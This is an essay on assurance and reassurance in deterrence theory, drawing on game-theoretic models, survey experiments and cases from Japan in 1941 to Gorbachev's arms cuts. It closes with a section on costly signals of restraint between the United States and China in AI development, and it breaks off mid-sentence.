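# Reassurance in deterrence theory and credible signals of restraint between AI powers

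## Why a threat needs a promise of restraint

Deterrence means keeping another state from acting by threatening to punish it if it does. It became the central idea of nuclear strategy during the Cold War, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect its cities from nuclear attack and each relied on the threat of retaliation instead. Most writing on deterrence is about how a state convinces others that it has the weapons to carry out its threat and would use them. A smaller literature is about how it convinces them that they won't be punished if they hold back. A government that expects punishment either way gains nothing by holding back. This problem has returned in the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence.

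In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only with the implied addition "And if you stop I won't." That implied promise is the assurance. It is necessary because a threat is meant to give someone a choice, and they have none if they will be shot either way.

Schelling set out the premises in the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Brute force can take or hold things directly, but the power to hurt works only by changing what someone else decides to do. The victim therefore has to see the pain as depending on their own behaviour and know which behaviour will avoid it. The argument also assumes that the two sides' interests are not completely opposed, because a state that enjoyed its rival's suffering for its own sake would keep inflicting it whatever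 the rival did.

Deterrence depends on both the threat and the assurance that a state which complies will not be punished. Suppose a state gains G by defying a threat and would lose H if punished. Let p be the probability of punishment if it defies and q the probability if it complies. Defiance is then worth G − pH and compliance −qH, so the state does better to comply only when (p − q)H is greater than G. With H at 100, G at 20 and p at 0.9, a state that trusts the assurance (q = 0.1) complies, while one that distrusts it (q = 0.8) defies, even though both find the threat equally believable.

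Schelling found the same structure in amnesties for rebels, in library campaigns that forgive old fines, and in his own home. His vague threat to get angry at a child lost all its effect once another child pointed out that he was already angry.

### Deterrence, compellence and surprise attack

Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make another state do something or stop doing it. Assurances are harder to give with these threats than with deterrent ones. A deterring state prepares its defences and waits, and each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots confirms its promise of restraint. A compelling state has to move first, set a deadline and say how much it wants, such as how far the other side must go back. It also has to promise that if the other side moves back a mile, it will not then try for a second. Schelling thought that little except a long record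 of keeping its word could show in advance that a state would keep this promise.

He warned that Western governments tended to forget about the assurances in deterrent threats because they are usually implicit. Forgetting them is most dangerous where striking first brings an advantage. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a stronger reason to attack, and to do it sooner, so the threat encourages the attack it was meant to prevent. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, compares such a state to a man held at gunpoint who may grab for the gun if he thinks the other person will shoot regardless.

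### Assurance and reassurance

"Assurance" and "reassurance" can refer to three different things. Schelling's assurance is tied to a particular threat and covers only what happens if the target complies. Reassuring a rival is broader and means trying to convince it that one's intentions in general are not aggressive, whether or not one is demanding anything. Reassuring an ally means showing that one would fight on its behalf. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) separates the three. The distinction matters because extra troops that reassure an ally may well alarm the rival across the border. Restraint towards a rival involves only the first two.

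Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state bargaining over a disputed prize exaggerates how far its goals conflict with its opponent's, in order to extract more. A state that is trying to reassure its opponent plays the conflict down. For a threat with an assurance attached to work, the target has to believe that the threatening state is hostile enough to carry out the threat but moderate enough to stop there.

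### Threats against frightened states

The political scientists Janice Gross Stein and Richard Ned Lebow used this point to criticize deterrence itself. They argued that deterrence theory treats the challenger as an opportunist who looks for weakly defended prizes. In the cases they studied, leaders had often challenged a stronger opponent because they felt vulnerable, at home or abroad, and thought that doing nothing would be worse. Threatening such leaders with harsher punishment does little to change their minds and may deepen their fear. Leaders who believe they must act also tend to persuade themselves that they will succeed, and to discount warnings. On this view, deterrence has a fair chance only against leaders who mainly hope for gain, are free to hold back, judge the military balance fairly accurately and are vulnerable to the particular threat.

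Japan's decision for war in 1941 is a standard case, which the political scientist Reid Pauly retells in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil and cut off those exports to force Japan to stop its expansion. On August 28 the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions. President Roosevelt responded on September 3 with two further conditions, and on November 26, when the ambassador was ready to comply, he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that no concession would end the embargo and chose war against a country they knew to be much stronger. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can explain that choice by itself, given how militaristic the Japanese government was. Still, the sequence of offers and added demands makes it hard to argue that coercion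 failed only because the American threat was too weak.

Lebow's later count of wars supports the criticism of deterrence better than the emphasis on fear. Of 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers, he attributed 19 to security. He found that standing, the wish for rank and recognition, was a primary or secondary motive in 62. A leader who fights for standing may also be hard to deter, but a promise of safety would not satisfy him.

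Stein (1991), in *Reassurance in international conflict management*, took up the alternative strategy. The forms of reassurance that she and Lebow describe vary a good deal in ambition:

- **Restraint.** A government avoids adding to the pressures that push its rival towards force.
- **Norms of competition.** Washington and Moscow tacitly accepted that either might step in to save a Middle Eastern ally from catastrophic defeat.
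- **Limited security regimes.** From 1974 the United States passed Egypt and Israel intelligence about each other's military dispositions, which gave both more warning of an attack.
- **Reciprocity and trade-offs.** Rivals exchange concessions step by step, or settle one dispute against another.
- **Irrevocable commitment.** A leader takes a step that is costly and that nobody can take back.

The usual example of an irrevocable commitment is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977. Egypt had launched a surprise attack on Israel four years earlier and did not recognise it. Peaceful statements from Egypt would have been weak evidence of its intentions, since a government preparing another attack would have said the same things. After sounding out the Israelis in secret, Sadat announced publicly that he was willing to go to Jerusalem, then went and spoke about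 peace before the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The visit was better evidence of his intentions than any statement because he could not undo it and it exposed him to fury at home and across the Arab world. It also appealed directly to the Israeli public, which removed a constraint on Prime Minister Menachem Begin and gave him a political reason to respond. Israel agreed to withdraw from the Sinai Peninsula, and Egypt agreed to recognise Israel. Sadat never won over much of Egypt's political and military elite, and soldiers opposed to his policies killed him in 1981.

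Sadat's visit contributed a great deal to peace, but it was not the only cause. Both governments had learned from the 1973 war how little they could gain by fighting, Sadat wanted Western aid and investment, and President Carter had to carry proposals between two leaders who could not agree face to face. Successes like this one also don't show how often a similar gesture would have met with contempt.

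Defenders of deterrence worry that a greedy state will pocket a concession and ask for another. A security seeker prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival, but a greedy state prefers to exploit. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) gives the conventional advice for a greedy opponent, which is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages and communicating resolve. The security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety frighten the other, arises only with an insecure opponent. Since governments cannot see directly which kind they face, they may mistake a greedy state for an insecure one or the reverse, and either mistake is dangerous.

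The objection is stronger against broad reassurance, which may mean giving up weapons, territory or position before the rival has shown what it wants. It is weaker against the assurance in a deterrent threat, because a state that promises not to attack if its rival complies still keeps the ability to attack. Pauly (2025), in *Deterrence, Reassurance and the North Korean Nuclear Standoff*, calls deterrence and reassurance complementary and thinks most people's instinct to the contrary is wrong.

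### The assurance dilemma

Threats and assurances are complementary, but Pauly describes a trade-off between them, the "assurance dilemma," in which the steps that make a threat credible undermine the promise not to carry it out. In terms of p and q, massing troops on a border raises the probability of punishment after defiance, but it may also raise the probability of punishment after compliance. If both rise by the same amount, the target has no more reason to comply than before.

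Pauly begins with evidence that threats by powerful states often fail. His book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, and another in which stronger states achieved their compellent aims in 36 percent of cases. These figures probably understate what power can do, because a weak state that expects to lose often gives way before anyone issues a threat. But they do suggest that strength alone doesn't reliably predict whether a threat will succeed.

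He offers three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after giving in:

- **Entangled demands.** South Africa's government refused in the 1970s and 1980s to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about nuclear weapons.
- **Spoilers.** A third party may be able to punish on its own account, as Israel could while the United States negotiated with Iran.
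- **Incriminating concessions.** A government that admits to a secret programme hands its adversary new grounds for punishment. Iraq in the 1990s consistently admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew.

The threatening state can remedy each problem by tying each demand to a separate penalty, bringing spoilers under control, or showing the target how much it already knows. In their talks with Libya, American and British negotiators excluded spoilers and shared intelligence, and in 2003 Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme. Eight years later American and British aircraft helped to topple him, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

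Pauly interprets the Cuban missile crisis the same way, citing Soviet archives which indicate that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept President Kennedy's terms, including an American pledge not to invade Cuba, without the secret US offer to remove missiles from Turkey. He acknowledges that few scholars share this view.

Pauly's main evidence comes from the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, all under pressure from much stronger opponents. He expects the dilemma to be acute in such cases, so they are weaker evidence about rivals of similar strength. Iran's behaviour in 2003 also fits his argument less well, because it scaled back its weapons work after the American invasion of Iraq although nobody had tried to assure it. Pauly replies that the concession was only partial, and that targets accept a bigger risk of betrayal when the threatened harm is worse. The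 arithmetic supports the second point, since compliance remains the better choice at higher values of q as H grows.

### What survey experiments add

Researchers can rarely separate the effect of a threat from the effect of an assurance in historical cases, so Cebul and colleagues tried to do so by experiment. In their theory, power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less credible. Because a stronger state is more likely to win a war, it is more likely to carry out its threat, but also more likely to make another demand after its opponent complies. A reputation for restraint should make the assurance more credible without weakening the threat, because a state that has left compliant opponents alone has shown that its aims are limited and has a good reputation to lose.

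In March 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans read a story set in 2025. In it, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China threatens to take "more active measures" if Washington refuses and says it looks forward to peaceful relations if Washington agrees. Respondents took the role of an adviser to the president. Half, chosen at random, read that China had military superiority in the region, and the other half read that the United States did. In a separate random split, half read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands, and the other half read that it had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. The figures below are average differences in scale points, calculated without control variables.

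| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

The record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. This qualifies the assurance dilemma, because the record made the promise more believable without visibly weakening the threat. Power helped coercion on balance in this scenario, since it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The effects are modest. Power by itself accounts for under 1 percent of the variation in how far respondents trusted the assurance, and China's record for about 2 percent. Cebul and colleagues report that, with the strictest correction for multiple tests, the effect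 of power on the assurance falls just short of statistical significance in the simplest model but is significant once they add controls.

The scenario also doesn't separate the effect of breaking a bargain from the effect of behaving more aggressively, because a China that pressed Vietnam had done both. An experiment in May 2024 separated them, though it concerned reassurance in the broad sense, with no demand involved. In the experiment, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up at some point in the 2030s. Some of them also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. That information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought them likely to be believable by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an ally, the drops were 0.16 points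 and a statistically uncertain 5 percentage points. Other measures, such as willingness to work with the government, changed much less, and they fell no more for China than for Japan. Breaking a promise therefore seems to reduce a rival's credibility more than it reduces willingness to cooperate with that rival.

Answers from citizens may not show how governments would act. Cebul and colleagues argue that citizens are a hard test, because officials think further ahead and so should worry more about what a rival will demand next. When they reran their analysis on the 296 respondents over 40 with a college degree, a rough stand-in for officials, the effect of China's record on willingness to resist was about 50 percent larger. Even so, these respondents are very different from national security officials. A bigger problem is that the scenario presents China's record as a settled fact. Real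 governments argue about whether a rival kept its word, and they also have to consider intelligence reports, allies and domestic opponents. The experiments are good evidence that people readily draw these inferences, but they provide only weak evidence of how much the inferences matter in an actual crisis.

### When an assurance is necessary

Schelling held that any coercive threat needs a corresponding assurance. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) uses a formal model to reach a narrower conclusion. Most disputes have a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Threats are widely useful because they secure a better settlement within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, which can happen in the model when the sides place too little value on intermediate outcomes or when power is shifting.

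The two positions are closer than they look. War is costly, so a state that has got what it wanted usually has little reason to fight, and its implied promise of restraint is believable without further effort. Kydd and McManus ask when a state must do more to make that promise believable. Pauly thinks that bargaining theorists take the promise too much for granted, and his cases of targets that were punished after they complied support him, at least where one side is far stronger.

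The implied promise fails most clearly when power is shifting. If a concession today would leave a state weaker tomorrow, it has to consider what its rival will demand then, and it may prefer to fight while it still can. Yoder adds two conditions from the same body of work. The target must be unsure how far the other side's ambitions extend, and the state offering the assurance must prefer settling for less to fighting. An assurance therefore requires a state to give something up, which explains why governments do not offer one with every threat.

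The need to pair a threat with a promise of restraint also explains the appeal of a false promise. Kydd and McManus apply their model to the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when Hitler told Britain and France that this German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia was his last territorial demand in Europe. They let him take it, and Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications. German troops entered Prague less than six months later.

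## How a state can show that it is not aggressive

Hitler could make his promise whether or not he planned to keep it, so it gave Britain and France no evidence about his plans. To be believed, a sincere government has to do something that an aggressive one would be unwilling to do.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, two governments can become enemies even if neither wants to attack the other. One buys tanks to protect itself. Its neighbour can't tell whether the tanks are for defence or invasion, so it buys tanks too, and the first government concludes that it was right to worry. The cause is uncertainty, since neither would have a reason to arm against the other if each were sure that the other only wanted security.

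The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed a solution in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his model, two states each choose whether to cooperate, for instance by limiting arms, or to defect. Each state knows whether it is a security seeker or greedy, but doesn't know which the other is. Its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker. If the states meet only once, a greedy state always defects, and a security seeker cooperates only if its trust is high enough.

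In Kydd's model, the states interact over two rounds, each of which settles part of what is at stake. A gesture in the first round reassures if it is risky enough that a greedy state would not make it, yet safe enough that a security seeker would. His central condition is that security seekers are more willing than greedy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why this is plausible. Both types lose the same amount if the other side exploits their cooperation, but a greedy state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit.

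### A worked example

Suppose that the payoffs per unit of stakes are as follows.

| Outcome | Security seeker | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It exploits the other | 2 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| The other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

In a single round, a security seeker that expects the other state to cooperate with probability q gets 3q by cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) by defecting. Cooperating is better only if q is at least 1/2. Suppose trust, p, is 0.4. Greedy states never cooperate in a single round, so q is at most 0.4. Two security seekers will therefore both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

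Now suppose that a share a of the stakes is at issue in a first round and the rest in a second, and that each state treats cooperation in the first round as proof that the other is a security seeker, and defection as proof that it is greedy. With a = 0.6, a security seeker that cooperates in the first round has a 0.4 chance of meeting another security seeker, in which case both cooperate throughout and it gets 3. Otherwise it gets nothing in the first round and 0.4 in the second, when both sides defect. Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.44. If it defects in the first round, it gets 1.6 against a security seeker, which then stops cooperating, and 1 against a greedy state. Its expected payoff is then only 1.24, so it cooperates.

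A greedy state that imitates it can expect 1.60. It gains from exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, but only 40 percent of the stakes are left by then. It can expect 1.72 by defecting at once, so it does not imitate. The same calculation gives different results for a smaller and a larger first step.

| Share of stakes in first round | Security seeker: cooperate / defect first | Greedy state: cooperate / defect first |
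|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.68 / 1.08 | 2.00 / 1.24 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 / 1.24 | 1.60 / 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 / 1.36 | 1.30 / 2.08 |

At 0.6, only security seekers send the signal, so each side learns the other's type, and two security seekers can then cooperate over everything that remains. At 0.2, a greedy state gives up so little by cooperating in the first round that it would do so too. If both types cooperate, trust stays at 0.4, and a security seeker still has no good reason to cooperate in the second round. (In Kydd's model, greedy states imitate security seekers only some of the time in such cases, because a gesture that everyone made would persuade nobody and so gain them nothing.) At 0.9, even a security seeker finds the risk too great, so both types defect.

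In general, security seekers take the first step if a is no more than 2p, which is 0.8 here, and greedy states do not imitate it if a is at least 3p/(1 + 3p), or about 0.55. When trust is lower, the first step must be smaller and the range of sizes that work is narrower. At p = 0.2, the step must be between 0.375 and 0.4.

Kydd concluded that security seekers can find a suitable signal "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with," but this depends on the payoffs. A suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero if exploitation is worth exactly as much to a greedy state as mutual cooperation is to a security seeker, as Yoder and Haynes assume. In the example, exploitation is worth more, and once trust falls below 1/6, greedy states will imitate any step that a security seeker would risk. The same happens if the later prize is so large that every available first step is trivial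 beside it. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds because everyone expects it. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to cooperate, but it means that states may not send a good signal even when one exists.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried to convince the West in the late 1980s that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist. Kydd considers the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed on December 8, 1987, the first important costly signal. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, was the first superpower agreement to reduce nuclear arsenals.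 The Soviet Union gave up far more missiles than the United States, destroying 1,846 by May 1991 compared with 846 American ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side's inspectors watched the other's work.

A year after the signing, Gorbachev announced in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988) that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years and ask for nothing in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and Soviet forces in those countries would shrink by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. The withdrawals included assault landing and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly for attacking.

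These cuts fit Kydd's description of a good signal fairly well. They reduced the ability to invade Western Europe, which a greedy state would have wanted to keep, but did not leave the Soviet Union defenceless. The British minister William Waldegrave told the UK Parliament (1988) that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times as many. The Soviet Union also kept its long-range nuclear weapons.

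Sceptics could use the same figures to argue that Gorbachev had given up too little for the gesture to be convincing. The Heritage Foundation, in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, pointed to the advantage the Warsaw Pact would retain and asked whether the withdrawn tanks would be destroyed or moved further back. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Gorbachev needed to look less threatening to relieve the economic pressure of the arms race. He had told colleagues in November 1988 that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military. A greedy leader short of money might have made similar cuts and waited until he could fund a new build-up.

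Documents on the speech collected by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, show that the cuts were surprising and that they persuaded some people more than others. Two weeks earlier, American intelligence analysts had written that Moscow preferred to negotiate mutual reductions. They thought it might reorganise its units to fight better and present this as a unilateral cut. Brent Scowcroft, who was about to become President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, later described the speech as largely rhetorical and opposed an early summit. The two countries did not sign their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until 1991. Gorbachev was more satisfied. According to Politburo minutes from late December in the same collection, he told colleagues that critics could no longer complain that the Soviet Union had offered nice words without withdrawing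 a single tank.

Gorbachev's concessions are good evidence that costly gestures can help end a rivalry. They are weaker evidence for the exact mechanism in Kydd's model, in which one well-chosen step reveals a state's type. Officials who saw the same step disagreed about it, and Western opinion changed after several years of gestures. The change had also begun before the largest military cuts. In May 1988, six months before the speech, Reagan stood in Red Square and said that calling the Soviet Union an evil empire belonged to another time.

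### Reforms at home

Gorbachev's actions inside the Soviet Union may partly explain that earlier change. In 1986 he released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Over the next two years he relaxed censorship, legalised some private business and let many more Soviet Jews emigrate. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics.

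Such reforms can build trust at less risk than arms cuts. A state that disarms does badly if its rival doesn't, so a security seeker with little trust may not dare to start. When a government frees political prisoners, most of the drawbacks and benefits are domestic, whatever its rival does. In the worked example, a first step of 0.9 was too risky only because a greedy rival could exploit it. If a security seeker's payoff from reform depends little enough on the rival, the risk of exploitation doesn't limit how big a reform it can attempt. It can then begin with a dramatic change and leave arms control until there is more trust.

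Domestic reform can reassure a rival only if the rival believes that a government's choices at home are connected with its aims abroad. The connection is imperfect, since a government may liberalise its economy to afford a stronger army. Illiberal measures can also reassure. American officials warmed to the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser after he suppressed Egypt's Communists in 1958, because this suggested he was less close to Moscow than they had feared.

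The Soviet case doesn't show how much the domestic reforms contributed, because they coincided with the missile treaty and a withdrawal from Afghanistan. Reforms that create little danger from a rival may still be very dangerous to a government in other ways. Gorbachev's reforms loosened the Communist Party's hold on the country, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### The offensive realist objection

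Offensive realists, who hold that states must compete for power because no world government can protect them, doubt that reassurance can work at all. They argue that suitable signals rarely exist. When a state feels insecure, any gesture large enough to convince its rival is too dangerous to make. If a state feels safe enough to make such a gesture, a greedy state can safely make it too and wait for a better opportunity to attack. They conclude that states should assume the worst about each other.

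Kydd's model is a strong reply to the claim that rational states can never reassure each other, because it shows how they could. It does not show that people behave this way. Yoder and Haynes tested whether they do in an experiment with 321 participants at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates.

The computer paired participants at random and made each one either a security seeker or a greedy player. They knew their own type and the probability that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 for mutual cooperation and $0.67 for defecting against a partner who cooperated. For greedy players, these two amounts were reversed. Both types earned $0.33 if both players defected and nothing if they cooperated and their partner defected. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number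 between 0.2 and 2. Between rounds, each player saw what the other had done and could earn $0.50 by guessing the other's type. The experiment produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

The results generally matched the theory. Pairs of security seekers cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate. At the lowest stakes, security seekers sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals, so cooperation was weak evidence that a player was a security seeker. At the highest stakes, they sent nearly 85 percent of them, but many security seekers were too cautious to cooperate. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when the stakes were higher.

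Levels of cooperation were much lower than predicted:

- **Overall.** In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of security seekers should have cooperated in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the best rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 percent.
- **High trust.** When each player had a two-thirds chance of being a security seeker, cooperation between security seekers peaked at 54 percent.
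- **Low trust.** When the chance was one third, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Security seekers defected in the first round 43.4 percent of the time when cooperating would have been rational, given how other participants actually behaved. This cost them money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating first was worth an average of $0.91 and defecting first $0.65. They seem to have defected partly out of excessive pessimism. In the cases where cooperating first was rational, security seekers who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Those who defected also raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate.

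Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. That seems right, although students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how far governments share the bias. Officials may reason more carefully than students, but players in the experiment knew the exact odds that their partner was a security seeker and the exact value of each outcome. Governments have to guess at both, which should make reassurance harder for them.

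### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Few scholars doubt that a state can convince a rival it is willing to fight. Yoder gives three reasons why it is harder to convince a rival of peaceful intentions.

When a state is growing more powerful, its reassurances become less believable and its threats more so. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because a hostile act might provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. Its cooperation is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but American observers knew that an ambitious China would have been just as patient. A rising state's threats to fight are more believable because it will only become more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

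Honest states also tend to lose more by reassuring a rival than by deterring one. A leader who publicly vows to defend a territory, and means it, never suffers the political damage of backing down. But cutting the army to reassure a rival immediately makes even a sincere state more vulnerable, both to that rival and to other countries. Public promises of restraint are a weak substitute, because voters seem to punish leaders less for breaking them than for backing down from a threat. Sincere states may therefore make only small gestures, which greedy ones can easily imitate.

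Finally, it may be unclear what a gesture is about. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect a desire for natural resources, military power in the region, control over shipping or national prestige. The United States has much more reason to worry about some of these motives than others, and a China with wide ambitions would claim to have the harmless ones. States that are bargaining have more reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s the United States let it be known that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to fight over Berlin more believable.

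Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible, and the Soviet case supports him. But Gorbachev seems to have had an advantage that a rising power lacks. The Soviet Union was in relative decline, so Western governments had less reason to fear that he was cooperating only until it grew stronger.

### Rewarding cooperation and learning from it

The usual advice for dealing with a rival whose intentions are unclear is to reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) identifies a drawback of this policy. If a state reliably rewards cooperation, a greedy rival has a strong incentive to cooperate for the reward, so its cooperation reveals little about its intentions. A state that rewards cooperation less generously learns more from it, because the rivals who still cooperate are more likely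 to be sincere. But it loses the immediate benefits of cooperation with rivals who would have cooperated for the reward.

Whether a state should care more about a rival's good behaviour or about learning its aims depends largely on whether power is shifting. If a greedy rival will never be strong enough to do much harm, its good behaviour is valuable even when it is insincere. If the rival is rising, learning its aims early may be worth some lost cooperation. Yoder describes two ways a declining state might learn them. It can adopt a limited policy of containment and keep to it however the rival behaves, so that a greedy rival has less to gain by pretending. It can also withdraw from a region and see whether the rival takes advantage. This removes a reason for the rival to hide its aims, but the declining state may lose its influence there.

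## Costly signals of restraint in US–China competition over AI

Western officials who doubted Gorbachev could count the tanks he withdrew, but rivals in AI have much less to count. The same model can write office software, find flaws in another country's networks or help plan a military operation, and private companies do most of the development. A government can watch its rival build a data centre, but it can't tell from the outside what the rival will do with it.

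In *Decoding Intentions*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the theory of costly signals to AI competition. They worry that governments and companies competing to deploy better systems will misread one another and escalate unintentionally. A company's interests can differ from those of its home state, so foreign officials may mistake a commercial decision for national policy. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as an accidental shoot-down, than after an error by an AI-directed system. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage expects mistrust to make AI less safe, because developers who fear that others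 will take advantage of them will cut corners to keep up.

### The four mechanisms

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that they differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Each of these can vary in two ways, which gives four mechanisms, and Imbrie and colleagues found examples of all four in AI.

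| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments, such as a pledge to test models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Licensing rules, test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Long-term verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres |
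| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the sender can recover it | Models whose reasoning people can interpret |

Most of Quek's examples concern resolve. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from Guantánamo Bay in 1962 was a reducible cost, because it would have made a war over Cuba less costly.

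CSET's summary defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands and roughly fits reducible costs, since a sender that breaks its word loses the chance to recover those costs. It doesn't fit sunk or installment costs, which the sender incurs even if it keeps every promise. The difference matters because a sunk cost can persuade only by revealing what kind of state the sender is, while tying hands can also change what the sender does.

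The payoffs in the earlier worked example show why sunk costs are a poor way to signal restraint. Winning a rival's cooperation raises a security seeker's payoff from 1 to 3, but it raises a greedy state's from 1 to 4, because a greedy state can exploit the cooperation. The greedy state would therefore give up as much as 3 to be trusted, and the security seeker only 2. If a signal costs both the same, a greedy state will send any signal that a security seeker would. A signal of restraint therefore has to cost a greedy state more than it costs a security seeker. Signals of resolve don't have this problem, because the state that cares more about a dispute is the one willing to bear more cost.

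A state can reassure its rival by tying its hands, which here means promising not to exploit the rival and incurring a penalty T if caught breaking the promise. Let d be the probability that a breach is detected. A greedy state gets 3 by keeping the promise and 4 − dT by breaking it, so it keeps the promise only if dT is greater than 1. If T is 2, it keeps the promise when the chance of detection is 60 percent but breaks it when the chance is 40 percent. When detection is likely enough, the rival is safe from exploitation even if it never learns whether the state is greedy.

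Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 was extremely costly. The sunk-cost and reducible-cost groups read that the country had already incurred the cost, the installment group that it would incur the cost over time, and the tied-hands group that it would incur the cost only if it did not carry out the threat. A high cost made the threat more believable under every mechanism, but a low cost did so only when it was reducible. The participants judged threats, so the results are weak evidence about promises of restraint.

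### Would a greedy state do the same?

Imbrie and colleagues' main military example of tying hands is a pledge to keep a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear command and control. The pledge is worth having, but a greedy state would lose little by making it, because no government wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. The pledge also doesn't restrict the use of AI in cyberattacks, surveillance or conventional weapons. And a rival would struggle to detect a breach, because a system that advises an officer may differ from one that decides by only a few lines of code.

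Test facilities are no better as evidence of restraint. A state that plans to use AI weapons will test them to make sure they work. Licensing is somewhat better evidence because it can slow a state's own companies, but governments also license technology to control it at home. China already requires companies to register many algorithms with its internet regulator, and the Communist Party's wish to control information is enough to explain that requirement.

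Verification and chip accounting come closest to what Kydd's theory requires. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so an accurate record of where those chips are and what they are running would make a secret build-up harder. A state with something to hide would lose more by allowing such checks than a state with nothing to hide. The weakness, on Quek's analysis, is that a sender can stop incurring some installment costs but not others. Inspections are usually the kind it can stop, so a state could admit inspectors while it was behind and expel them once it was ahead. Expelling them would warn the other state, but possibly too late. Imbrie and colleagues point out that transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. Even a security seeker may refuse inspections that would expose its best models to theft, so a refusal doesn't prove that a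 state is greedy.

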